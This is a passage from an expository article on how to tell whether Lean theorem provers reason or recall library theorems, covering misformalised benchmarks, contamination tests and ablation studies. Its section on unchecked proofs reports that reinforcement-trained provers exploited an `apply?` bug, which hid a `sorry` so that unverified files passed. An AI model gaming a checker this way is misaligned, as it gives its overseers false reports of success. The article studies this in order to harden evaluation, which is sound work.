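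The wording of a formal statement can also affect how much a prover can take from the library. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from Rudin's analysis textbook, where the exercise is to split a closed set into a countable set and a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points). Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet first appeared, so the original formal statement spelled out the condition. ProofNet# uses the library's later `Perfect` predicate, which gives a prover access to many more ready-made results. One of them is the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, which is stated with `Perfect` and is essentially the exercise. A prover given the older wording must show that the two definitions agree before it can use these results.

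Some problems need a strong theorem that Mathlib lacks. *On the number of elite primes* (2026), a number theory paper whose theorems are all formalised in Lean, relies on the Brun–Titchmarsh inequality, an upper bound on how many primes an arithmetic progression contains in a given range. Mathlib lacked the inequality in November 2026, so the formal theorems that need it include it as a hypothesis. A prover tested on a benchmark can't add a hypothesis, because that would change the statement. It would have to prove the inequality or find a proof that doesn't use it.

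Even a problem that looks close to Dirichlet's theorem can require mathematics that Mathlib lacks. The Lean evaluation problem *Hardy–Littlewood sign-change for the prime race mod 4* compares the number of primes up to x that leave remainder 3 modulo 4 with the number that leave remainder 1. The task is to prove that each count overtakes the other infinitely often as x grows. Mathlib has Dirichlet's theorem and the definitions needed to state the problem, but according to the problem's description, the necessary analysis is well beyond the library. Dirichlet's theorem shows that there are infinitely many primes of both types, but not which type has more primes up to a given x.

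### Disguised problems and degrees of reasoning

Suppose a prover has to show that infinitely many primes are not the sum of two squares. Dirichlet's theorem implies that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. But the theorem doesn't involve squares, so the prover also has to work out that no such prime is a sum of two squares. This is true because a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so a sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2.

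This proof combines construction with lookup. The prover looked up the result that there are infinitely many such primes, and constructed the connection between squares and remainders. Whether the proof should be classified as lookup or construction depends on which step the problem was meant to test, and the definitions don't specify that.

Recognizing that a known theorem applies to an unfamiliar problem is a skill mathematicians rely on, so a citation in the last line seems a poor reason to call a proof recall. But the model may also remember the connection between the theorem and the problem. For example, it is a standard textbook fact that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are never sums of two squares.

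It therefore makes more sense to treat reasoning as a matter of degree than as something a proof either shows or doesn't. A prover that begins with a library theorem may have to do any of the following before the problem is finished:

- rewrite the goal so that the theorem applies to it
- prove a hypothesis of the theorem that is not obvious
- combine the theorem with another one from a different area
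- introduce an object that appears in neither the problem nor the cited theorems, such as 4·n! − 1

These don't form a single scale. Twenty steps of rewriting may need less insight than one well-chosen number.

One way to compare two proofs is to ask how much of the problem would be left for a capable student who was given the statements of the theorems each proof cites. `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` would leave nothing of the large-primes problem, and with Dirichlet's theorem the exercise about remainder 5 modulo 6 would take a minute. But a student who knows only that every number other than 1 has a prime factor, and that the numbers up to n divide n!, would still have to find nearly all of Euclid's argument. The comparison is only rough, because the factorial in the second fact is itself a hint.

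### Different proofs that still do the work

A proof that differs from the expected one may still solve the hard part of the problem. The survey *Euclid's theorem on the infinitude of primes* (2012) lists proofs that use Fibonacci numbers, continued fractions and Fermat's little theorem, among other things. Its later version includes proofs from 2022. One of the listed proofs combines Lagrange's theorem with Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2^p − 1. Suppose p is the largest prime, and let q be a prime factor of 2^p − 1. The powers of 2 modulo q then repeat every p steps and no sooner, so p divides q − 1 by Lagrange's theorem. Therefore q is larger than p, which contradicts the assumption.

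This argument replaces n! + 1 with a different number and cites Lagrange's theorem, a substantial result about groups. That theorem does not directly concern how many primes there are, and the prover still has to produce a prime larger than the supposed largest one. If the exercise is meant to test that step, the Mersenne proof passes just as Euclid's does, whereas citing `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` avoids the step. *Infinitude of Primes*, part of a Lean project that collects different proofs of the same results, defines the statement separately so several proofs can share it.

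In research, it doesn't matter if a formal proof takes an unexpected route, because the purpose is to establish the result. *On the number of elite primes* proves one of its lemmas on paper using characters, a standard tool in number theory, while the Lean version proves it another way. An exercise, however, may be meant to test a particular method, such as the factorisation of n² − 1. A proof by remainders would then be valid but unintended. The Lean statement does not restrict the method of proof, so authors who care about the method have to record it separately.

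### Proofs of the wrong statement

An unintended proof differs from a misformalisation in that its formal statement is correct. When the statement is misformalised, the prover may do everything properly and still prove something other than the intended theorem.

One exercise in ProofNet# is to prove that every nonabelian group with six elements is isomorphic to S₃, the group of permutations of three objects. The copy that PAug hosts expresses "nonabelian" as `IsEmpty (CommGroup G)`, which means that no commutative group structure exists on the set of six elements, rather than that the group's own multiplication is noncommutative. Such a structure always exists, because one can number the elements from 0 to 5 and add modulo 6. The hypothesis therefore contradicts the group's size, and a prover can derive the conclusion from that contradiction without using any property of S₃.

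The same mistake makes another exercise impossible. The informal problem is to show that for n > 1 the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication. The Lean version is `IsEmpty (Group (ZMod n))`, which means that no operation makes those integers a group, but addition modulo n does. A prover's score on these two exercises doesn't show whether it knows the relevant group theory, because the six-element exercise can be proved without it and this one can't be proved.

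Something similar happened with one of the hundreds of open problems left by Paul Erdős, many of which volunteers have translated into Lean. In late 2025 the prover Aristotle solved problem 124 without human help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof is valid, but it proves an easier claim and so does not settle Erdős's question. A proof can mislead in this way even without a matching library theorem. Related work exposed a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a wrong condition in problem 480, where the translator had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

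To see how common such faults are in benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of them in 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems in all. They divide the faults into three groups:

- Fidelity issues arise when the Lean statement does not match the informal problem.
- Evaluation loopholes let a test accept something that does not demonstrate the intended ability, for example because a problem file contains an axiom that states the answer.
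- Maintenance issues include changes in Lean or Mathlib that break a problem or alter its meaning, and informal problems that were wrong from the start.

The audit's list of faults does not include citing a matching library theorem. The closest entry is a warning about tactics such as `decide`, which can solve an overly concrete problem by calculation. A benchmark can therefore pass the whole audit and still allow unintended proofs.

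The audit's automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, but most of these are warnings. Lean defines division by zero as 0, and for natural numbers it also defines 2 − 3 as 0. A checker flags any statement where it cannot rule out such a case, even if the statement is fine. On one benchmark, a language model reviewed the warnings and removed 35% of them as false alarms.

Of the findings, 398 are certified, meaning a program can confirm the fault, such as a counterexample or hypotheses that contradict each other. ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the certified findings, and the checkers flagged 199 uses of axioms or `sorry` in its files. The totals also count several versions of the same benchmark separately. Dividing 398 by 10,000 would therefore not give a meaningful error rate.

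The certified count also misses errors of meaning. The checkers certified one defect in ProofNet#, but PAug's copy contains at least the two described above. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could detect such errors, using 92 labelled problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so a person still has to check each flag.

Judging fidelity is hard for people too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use another exercise from Axler's textbook as an example of a missing hypothesis. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the solver has to find a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and whose image under T is the whole range. The Lean statement leaves out "finite-dimensional", which they describe as necessary, but the result holds without it. The axiom of choice,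 which Lean accepts, implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space works as U. The formal version is therefore more general than the exercise but still tests much the same idea.

To measure how faulty statements affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problem statements with certified faults. The originals were unprovable, so neither model they tested had solved any. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2, so the faults had been lowering both models' scores. Because the 20 problems were chosen for their faults, these results cannot show how much a whole benchmark's score would change. Both models are also small and date from 2025, so stronger provers might gain more from the same corrections.

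Faults can also raise scores, because a problem is usually easier to prove when a translator leaves out part of it. ProofNet# corrects such weakened statements in ProofNet, and the provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested did worse on the corrected version. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault and their effects cancel out, its overall score will look reasonable even though many individual results are wrong.

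### Proofs that Lean never checked

In every case so far, the kernel has verified a proof of some statement. A checker failure occurs when the system reports success without that verification. In Rute's (2025) forum thread, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Violeta Hernández distinguishes proofs that exploit the software from proofs of a statement other than the one claimed.

The best-documented example in benchmark results is the `apply?` bug. When the tactic failed to find a proof, it could fill the gap with a hidden `sorry` and suppress the usual warning, so a file that ended in `apply?` could look like a successful library lookup. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identified three cases in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results, one miniF2F solution and two PutnamBench solutions.

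The model need not have meant to cheat. Developers train such provers by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more common, and here the reward was for getting a file accepted. If a bug causes files to be accepted, training will favour outputs that trigger it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that increases their reward, and recommend the strictest available checks in both training and the final test.

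According to a summary in the same forum thread, a user named Wang Jingting noticed the faulty DeepSeek proofs in April 2025, and Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem would have exposed them. Partly in response, Rute called for a standard checker, and Lean's developers later released one called Comparator. Like SafeVerify, it compares a submitted proof with a target statement that someone trusted wrote in advance. Whoever writes that statement still has to check that it matches the informal problem and that Mathlib does not already contain a theorem that makes the exercise pointless.

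## What a single proof reveals about its origin

The quickest way to find out whether Mathlib makes an exercise trivial is to run `exact?` on its statement. An auditor can run this and several other checks after a prover has solved the problem. Some checks need only the finished file, while others need the model's log, repeated runs or access to the model's internal probabilities.

### Searching for a matching theorem

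If `exact?` finds a theorem that closes the goal, as it should for the large-primes problem, library lookup was possible. The prover may still have written out an argument without using the theorem.

A failed search is harder to interpret. *LeanSearch v2* (2026), which describes a search engine for Mathlib, notes that the library favours general theorems and discourages duplication. Many exercises are therefore in Mathlib only as special cases of broader theorems, and a prover may have to reshape the goal before the theorem applies. `exact?` does little reshaping, so it would probably miss Dirichlet's theorem when the exercise is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 modulo 4. A Loogle search for results that mention both `Nat.Prime` and `Set.Infinite` would find it, but an auditor would think of that search only if they already suspected that such a theorem existed.

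A statement's wording can also hide a match in the library, as in the exercise that spelled out the definition of a perfect set. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, instructs its agent to use the library's own predicates for notions such as "idempotent" whenever the definitions agree.

A problem may also follow from a few theorems together, even if no single theorem closes the goal. In one *LeanSearch v2* example, the supporting results come from three distant parts of Mathlib. A prover that remembers these results may have little left to do. The auditor has to search the version of Mathlib that the prover used, since a matching theorem may have been added later.

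### Listing the theorems a proof uses

Lean's tactics produce a proof term that names every theorem it applies, and a short program inside Lean can list those names. This is more reliable than reading the source file, because tactics such as `simp` apply theorems that don't appear there. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026), a page of teaching notes, describes how such a program could search everything a declaration depends on for one chosen axiom. An auditor could search for a matching library theorem in the same way.

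It is hard to decide how far the program should follow the dependencies. If it lists only what the main theorem cites directly, it misses any library citation that the prover puts in a helper lemma. If it follows every direct and indirect dependency, the list becomes misleading. Mathlib's proof of `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` uses Euclid's argument, so a one-line citation of that theorem also depends indirectly on everything Euclid's argument uses.

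A sensible compromise is to follow dependencies through the lemmas in the submitted file and stop at the first library theorem on each branch. For the one-line proof, this gives `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`. For the longer proof, it gives several small facts about factors and factorials, plus some auxiliary lemmas that `omega` inserts. The auditor still has to judge whether any of these results covers the central difficulty of the problem.

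The list can't show that the model copied out a proof in full. *ProofEvolve* (2026) describes a prover with a stock of 5,546 theorems and Lean-checked proofs that its base model wrote earlier. The prover can read these entries, but they never enter the Lean environment, so a proof that copies one does not depend on it. To look for leaks, a language model compares each test theorem with the entries retrieved for it and flags near-duplicates and any proof that would work if copied. This check works because the developers know what the prover read during the test, whereas they rarely know what a model read in training.

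### Why an axiom check does not help

Lean's built-in command `#print axioms` also follows a theorem's dependencies, but it reports only axioms. According to the Lean reference manual, these include axioms that a proof uses only through other proofs. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Quot.sound` (which makes related elements equal in a quotient) and `Classical.choice`. The command also lists `sorryAx` if a proof depends on a hidden `sorry`, such as those left by the `apply?` bug.

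The list of axioms a Lean proof depends on doesn't show whether the prover looked up a library theorem. Mathlib's theorems draw on the same three axioms, so citing one adds nothing suspicious to the list. Three axioms allow at most eight combinations, and Isak Colboubrani (2025), who was collecting examples on the Lean community's forum, had found four: no axioms, `propext` alone, `Quot.sound` alone, and all three. With so few possible results, the list can't identify which of more than 200,000 theorems a prover used.

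The result can also depend on details that have little to do with the source of an argument. In the teaching notes, a proof of "P or not P" that splits into two cases uses all three axioms, while the library's proof that addition of natural numbers is commutative uses none. Stricter tools don't show the source of an argument either. The manual describes lean4checker, which catches tactics that add theorems without a proper kernel check, but a genuine Mathlib theorem correctly passes that test.

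### Comparing the text with Mathlib's proof

Comparing the submitted file with Mathlib's source can catch a copied proof that the dependency list does not reveal. The auditor first has to remove superficial differences. The training-data filter in *Pythagoras-Prover* does this by standardizing variable names and stripping comments and formatting before it compares statements. Its limit is five tokens for Lean and ten for English, because formal code is less varied.

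That lack of variety matters more to an auditor than to a developer. When a filter raises a false alarm, the developer loses one training example, but an auditor who treats a common run of tactics as evidence of copying may reach the wrong conclusion about how a model works.

Old versions of Mathlib are worth including in the comparison. If a proof matches wording that contributors have since replaced, a prover with access only to the current library can't have copied it during the test. But the model may also have learned the proof from another Lean project, or translated one it memorized from an English textbook, and such a proof needn't resemble Mathlib's text.

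Bayes' rule gives a way to think about how much a match should count. Odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other, and the rule says:

```
odds of recall after a match = odds of recall before
    × P(match if recalled) / P(match if constructed)
```

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment:

| | Short, canonical proof | Long, idiosyncratic proof |
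|---|---|---|
| Chance of a verbatim match if recalled | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a verbatim match if constructed | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Effect of a match on the odds of recall | × 3 | × 500 |
| Probability of recall after a match, starting from 50% | 75% | 99.8% |
| Probability of recall after a match, starting from 20% | 43% | 99.2% |

A short proof may be the obvious one, so a model that constructs it will often write the same text as the library's proof. In that case, a match leaves considerable doubt about whether the model recalled the proof or reasoned its way to it.

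With these numbers, a mismatch looks more informative than a match. It multiplies the odds of recall by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, which lowers a starting probability of 50% to about 13%. But this assumes that a model nearly always reproduces a remembered proof word for word. If it does so only 60% of the time, a match raises the 50% to 67% and a mismatch lowers it to 36%. Short canonical proofs are therefore weak evidence either way.

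The factor of 500 depends heavily on the 0.001 chance of a coincidental match. That figure could come from assuming that the proof contains ten arbitrary choices, such as the order of two steps, with two equally likely options each. The chance of matching all ten is then 1 in 1,024. However, a model that has learned Mathlib's style will tend to choose as a Mathlib contributor would. If this raises the chance of a coincidental match to 0.05, the factor falls from 500 to 10. The strongest evidence of recall comes from matches in details that good style doesn't explain, such as an unnecessary step or a misspelt label.

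The calculation also holds only if the auditor compares the proof with one text chosen in advance, because someone who searches all of Mathlib for any resemblance will find some by chance.

### What the model's log adds

A verbatim match doesn't distinguish a proof the model remembered from one it had just read. The log of the run sometimes does. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, gives its Lean prover two search tools, Loogle and one that accepts descriptions in words. *AIProver* provides similar tools and also lets its agent search the text of Mathlib's source files. Each search is a separate call, so an auditor can look for the first place where a lemma's name appears:

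- If a query describes only the shape of a result and the tool returns the name, the model found the name by searching.
- If the first query already contains the exact name, the model probably remembered it and wanted to confirm it.
- If the name appears in a proof without any earlier search, the model either remembered it or worked it out from Mathlib's naming conventions.
- If the model first tries a name that Mathlib has since dropped, it probably learned the theorem from an older version.

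An agent's instructions affect how many searches appear in its log. *AIProver* warns its agent about invented lemma names and tells it to search whenever it isn't certain that a name exists. An agent that follows this advice will search for many lemmas it half remembers, so a high number of searches is not evidence of a poor memory.

The log is also much more useful for tracing names than ideas. It can show that `Nat.minFac_prime` came from Loogle, but the idea of looking at n! + 1 will usually appear in the model's output with no earlier source in the log.

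A model can explain a proof it has recalled, so the reasoning that many models write out before a proof doesn't show that they worked it out. Textbooks print Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes together with the reason for adding 1 to the product of primes, so one would expect a clear explanation from a model that memorised the proof as well as from one that derived it.

An auditor can just as easily mistake reasoning for recall. Suppose a model must prove that a vector is zero. It works through a difficult estimate to show that the vector's norm is zero, then finishes with `norm_eq_zero` from memory. An auditor who noticed only the remembered name might call this recall, although the model constructed the estimate, which was the hard part.

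Visible reasoning is still evidence of how a model found a proof. It is most useful when the model tries something specific, finds out why it fails and changes its approach to fix that problem. A model reciting a finished proof is less likely to produce this sequence. But some textbooks discuss false starts, so a model could recall those too, and the written reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the answer.

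### Sampling the same problem again

If a model has memorised a proof, it may produce nearly the same text every time. Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD) tests for this. The tester generates one answer with randomness switched off and 50 with the usual randomness, then counts the edits separating each of the 50 from the first. A large share of near-identical answers counts as a sign of memorisation.

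In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) tested CDD and other methods on MathCONTA, a dataset he built for the purpose. Its 100 problems have solutions in ordinary language, not Lean. Fifty come from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that all four tested models were trained on. The other fifty come from offline German textbooks, posts published after the models' training data ended, or Mathis himself.

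He used 70 problems to tune each method and 30 to test it. Across the four models, CDD classified 48% of the test cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Two models' answers varied so much that CDD found no near-identical ones, even on problems they had been trained on.

Lean proofs would probably recur more often, because many are only a line or two long, but that wouldn't make recurrence a better test. A model will submit the same line on every run if it finds the same lemma with Loogle each time, or if it constructs the only short proof. Several quite different proofs of the same theorem are somewhat more informative, because they show that the model doesn't depend on a single remembered text, although it could remember more than one.

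### Statistical tests for training data

All this would be easier if auditors could search the training data, but developers seldom publish it, and even partial openness leaves gaps. In their forum discussion, Rute and Poiroux considered Llemma, an open mathematical model whose developers had filtered ProofNet out of its additional training data. Llemma was built on Meta's Code Llama, and neither Rute nor Poiroux could be sure what Code Llama had been trained on, although its reported cutoff made it unlikely that the data included ProofNet.

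Researchers have therefore developed membership tests, which use a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. Most use the probabilities the model assigns to each token. One method, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens in a text, because even the surprising words of a memorised passage should be fairly predictable. It was the most accurate method on the MathCONTA test set, at 56%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 48% to 64%, which includes chance. Combining the methods by majority vote did not help. The test set was too small to rule out a modest advantage over chance, but even 64% accuracy would be too low for an auditor to rely on the result for a single problem.

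A larger comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), found similar results when it tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. It matched the seen and unseen texts for wording and length, and where possible for date and quality. It reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. The best methods reached 0.68, and CDD reached 0.52.

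The better methods averaged as much as 0.90 on purpose-built sets of school mathematics problems, but only 0.57 on general mathematical web pages, 0.59 on Python code and 0.64 on Java. Lean proofs have a rigid format like the school problems, but these results don't show whether the proofs would be as easy to detect.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, report much higher accuracy for a method called CoDeC, which tests a whole dataset:

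1. Measure how probable the model finds a text from the dataset, averaged over its tokens.
2. Put another randomly chosen text from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for the other texts, and report the percentage for which the extra text lowered the model's confidence.

The extra text usually helps when the dataset is unfamiliar, because it shows the model the format and style. A model trained on the dataset already knows these, and a second memorised text can interfere with its recall of the first. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. Across 13 models with known training data, the scores separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%.

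This isn't directly comparable with the 0.68 for single texts, because a dataset combines evidence from hundreds of texts and Shi and colleagues did not test CoDeC. The unseen datasets also came from different sources than the training data, including old books newly added to the Project Gutenberg website, news articles and an internal chat log, and many were more recent. Shi and colleagues found that such differences can change a method's AUC by as much as 0.42, in either direction. Better evidence for CoDeC comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CoDeC gave one small Qwen 2.5 model a score of 100% on the training problems and 27% on the test problems, which fits the developers' statement that they trained on the training problems and filtered out overlaps with the test problems.

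CoDeC does not classify individual texts, so it can't determine whether a particular Lean proof was in a model's training data. Training on closely related material also raises the score, so a high result doesn't prove that the model saw the dataset itself. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide. It also failed on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because the model's training for chat and reasoning disrupts its predictions of ordinary text.

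These studies also have not tried their methods on Lean proofs. Zawalski and colleagues included general code from GitHub, but none of their listed datasets is a Lean collection. Shi and colleagues left out Algebraic Stack, a part of OLMo 2's training data that contains mathematical proofs and code, because every candidate for unseen text shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data.

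A Lean version will probably have the same problem. Using only the newest Mathlib theorems as unseen examples would add another, because the test might then detect changes in naming and style over time. Mathlib also has many lemmas that differ only slightly, and such near-duplicates could distort CoDeC. When Zawalski and colleagues chose the most similar text as the extra one, the score for a seen dataset fell from 84% to 53%.

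Even if someone solved these problems and showed that a model had trained on Mathlib, which the library's presence on GitHub already makes likely, that would not show whether the training produced a particular proof. A model may be able to construct a proof without recalling it, even if the proof was in its training data.

MathCONTA offers a rough measure of how much exposure helps. The four models it tested solved 28% of the problems whose full solutions were in their training data and 20% of the new ones. The gap was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to about twice the observed gap. The models solved almost none of the hardest problems, whether or not they had seen the solutions. They had 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the figures don't show how well a leading prover of late 2026 would remember such solutions.

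The comparison also can't explain any single success. A model that solved a familiar problem might have solved it even if it had been unfamiliar. To find out whether the model needed a library theorem, an experimenter has to remove the theorem and run the model again.

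## Tests that change the names, definitions or library

If a prover regularly solves a problem with all of Mathlib but never does once a certain theorem is gone, it needed that theorem. Several experiments follow this logic by holding the mathematics fixed, removing one kind of support and measuring how far the success rate falls. The support may be a matching library theorem, the library's definitions, or the familiar names of its lemmas. Removing only one of these is hard because names, definitions and theorems in Mathlib are closely linked.

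### Removing the matching theorem

The most direct experiment removes the theorem that makes a problem trivial. It gives a measure of how much a prover relies on the library:

```
reliance = solve rate with the full library
         − solve rate without the matching theorem
           and everything that depends on it
```

If a prover solves 80 of 100 problems with all of Mathlib and 55 after the matching theorems are removed, its reliance is 25 percentage points. It may have cited a matching theorem in 60 of its 80 original proofs but been able to solve 35 of those problems without one. Reliance therefore measures how often a prover needs the matching theorems, which can be much less often than it uses them.

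The experimenter also has to exclude results that depend on the theorem. If only `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` were off limits, a prover could cite Mathlib's restatement that the set of primes is infinite and get the same result in a line or two. This doesn't require editing Mathlib, because a checker can trace all of a submitted proof's dependencies and reject the proof if they include the forbidden theorem. But the prover has to be told the rule, and its search tools should stop returning the forbidden results, or it will waste attempts on them.

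Some equivalent theorems may remain available because their proofs don't use the forbidden one. Dirichlet's theorem with q = 1 states that there are infinitely many primes, so it would have to be forbidden too. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) shows that this is a practical problem. Its tool compared 286,224 theorem statements from Mathlib and two smaller Lean libraries and found 1,020 equivalent pairs that its scripts classed as independently proved and that Mathlib's own duplicate checker had missed. The search covers only equivalent statements, so it would not flag a stronger theorem such as Dirichlet's. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) uses a hand-made list of library equivalents for each theorem it studies. It suggests automating the list by checking whether a short, time-limited tactic can prove the claim from each candidate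 theorem.

Another option is to test each theorem with the library as it stood just before that theorem was declared. Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) did this in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, where they tested automated proof tools on Mathlib theorems. This removes the theorem and everything built on it, but also much unrelated material that came later. They warn that an earlier theorem may already provide an equivalent result.

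The number of attempts also affects measured reliance, and looking only at pass@64 can miss a large dependence on the library. If a prover succeeds in half of its attempts at a problem with the theorem and in a tenth of them without it, reliance is 40 points with one attempt per problem. With 64 independent attempts, it is about 0.1 points, because the prover almost always succeeds at least once either way.

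Even a reliance of zero would not show that a prover constructs its arguments, because the model may still remember Mathlib's proof of the missing theorem. High reliance does not necessarily show a lack of reasoning either. Most mathematicians would also be stuck without Dirichlet's theorem if they had to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 2 on division by 5, because Euclid's method fails there. The measure is most informative for problems that have a manageable proof without the matching theorem, such as the exercise about remainder 5 on division by 6.

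### The closest experiments so far

No published study appears to have measured reliance in exactly this way on a Lean benchmark. Fan and DeDeo (2026) come closest in *Ablation and the Meno*. They built Meno, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and had it prove three theorems from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which also has a Lean version. The theorems are Russell's paradox, the fact that a set always has fewer elements than its power set, and the completeness of the real numbers. A whitelist blocked Mathlib's versions of the theorems and limited Meno to lemmas that Tao's Lean code had used up to that point in the book.

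Fan and DeDeo collected 36, 36 and 25 proofs of the three theorems under these rules. They collected another 29, 31 and 26 after also withholding tactics that can bring in the axiom of choice. Meno could therefore prove the theorems without citing Mathlib's versions. But these counts aren't success rates, and the study has no run with the full library for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much Meno relies on the library. All three theorems also have famous textbook proofs that the Claude models had almost certainly seen.

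An experiment in Rocq, another proof assistant, does compare success with and without a library. In *ProsaBuddy*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an agent to prove results about real-time scheduling, the study of whether a computer system can meet its deadlines. They tested it on 24 lemmas they had written that were not in Prosa, the main Rocq library for the subject. The agent proved 17 with access to all of Prosa and 12 with only the files needed to state the lemmas.

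This is broader than removing a matching theorem, because the agent lost all of the higher-level lemmas at once. The result also comes mostly from single runs. When the researchers repeated six of the lemmas five times with the full library, the agent failed once on each of three, so chance may account for one or two of the five losses. Both versions proved twelve lemmas. The restricted version sometimes used far more tokens on these, including 30.1 million on one lemma that took 1.3 million with the full library, but it used fewer on half of them.

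Both versions of the agent could read a human-written proof of each lemma, taken from the original paper or book, yet the restricted agent still failed on five. It lacked intermediate facts already proved in Prosa, and it would have had to prove those first. A drop like this measures the work a library saves at least as much as it measures missing ideas.

*TheoremBench* (2026) adds support instead of removing it. Each Lean problem has two versions. One is the bare theorem, and the other breaks the theorem into related parts and supplies relevant earlier results as explicit assumptions. A prover that succeeds only with the extra assumptions can use the surrounding theory but can't rebuild it. Because the second version supplies these results, the prover also doesn't have to recall their names.

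### TaoBench

TaoBench (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how provers do on the same exercises written with two sets of definitions. Its 150 exercises come from the Lean version of *Analysis I*, in which Tao builds many standard objects, including the natural numbers and sets, from scratch instead of using Mathlib's definitions. For each exercise, a program extracted the definitions needed to state it and put them in a single file that Lean could compile.

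They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite every exercise with Mathlib's standard definitions. A second step checked whether the two versions were equivalent, and human experts reviewed the results. The reviewers rated 108 pairs as fully equivalent. They rated another 31, about a fifth of the total, as nearly equivalent, meaning that the two versions were not strictly the same theorem because their definitions differed slightly, but the proof strategy was essentially the same. They corrected the other 11, though elsewhere the paper gives the number of corrected translations as 33.

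Every prover did worse on Tao's version:

| Prover | Attempts per problem | Mathlib version | Tao's version | Fall in points | Tao's version, definitions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.67% | 49.33% | 23.3 | 30.00% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.67% | 37.33% | 33.3 | 27.33% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.33% | 41.33% | 28.0 | 29.33% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no written reasoning | 128 | 54.67% | 38.00% | 16.7 | 27.33% |
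| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.00% | 22.00% | 28.0 | 20.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.00% | 47.33% | 22.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.67% | 52.00% | 12.7 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.67% | 46.00% | 14.7 | not tested |

The first five rows are specialised Lean provers (one model appears twice). Their average success rate fell by about 26 percentage points from 63.5% on the Mathlib version, a loss of about 41% of their successes. The last three rows are general-purpose models, which had only eight attempts per problem. GPT-5.1 still beat every specialised prover on Tao's version, although three of the specialised settings beat it on Mathlib's. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a better ability to use information in the prompt. These models all date from 2025, so the gap for the best provers of late 2026 may be very different.

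The fall depends heavily on how many new definitions an exercise needs. For the 35 exercises that need none, the models averaged 68.10% on the Mathlib version and 67.14% on Tao's. For the 34 exercises that need ten or more, they averaged 53.43% and 6.37%. This 47-point gap is between two versions of the same exercises, so it already allows for these exercises being somewhat harder even in Mathlib's terms.

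The drop is also concentrated in one part of the book. Set theory supplies 64 of the 150 exercises. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 52 of these in Mathlib's version and 25 in Tao's, a drop of 27 out of a net drop of 35 overall. In the chapter on the real numbers, it solved slightly more exercises in Tao's version, 19 of 25 compared with 17. The average of 26 points is therefore a poor predictor of results in another subject or with another set of definitions.

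### Two exercises in two versions

One exercise is to prove a form of backwards induction. If a property holds for some number n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

In Tao's version, the prover receives a new type of natural number. Addition is defined by recursion on the first number, and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a. An induction on a then proves the exercise, but it uses two facts:

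- m + 0 = m
- m + (a + 1) = (m + a) + 1

The recursion runs on the first number, so each fact needs its own induction. Tao's book proves both before it sets the exercise, so a student can use them. The benchmark file leaves them out because the extraction program kept only what Lean needs to compile the statement. The prover therefore had to identify the missing lemmas and prove them first.

The Mathlib version is easier than it looks because Mathlib has a general principle, `Nat.decreasingInduction`, that is essentially the exercise, so a prover can finish by looking it up in the library. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the 64 successful proofs cite it, so the fall from 64 to zero might mostly reflect the loss of a matching theorem or mostly the loss of ordinary support for arithmetic.

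The other example, the squeeze theorem, had the opposite result. The theorem states that if f ≤ g ≤ h, and f and h both approach the limit L at some point, then g approaches L there too. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version in 2 of 128 attempts and the Mathlib version in none.

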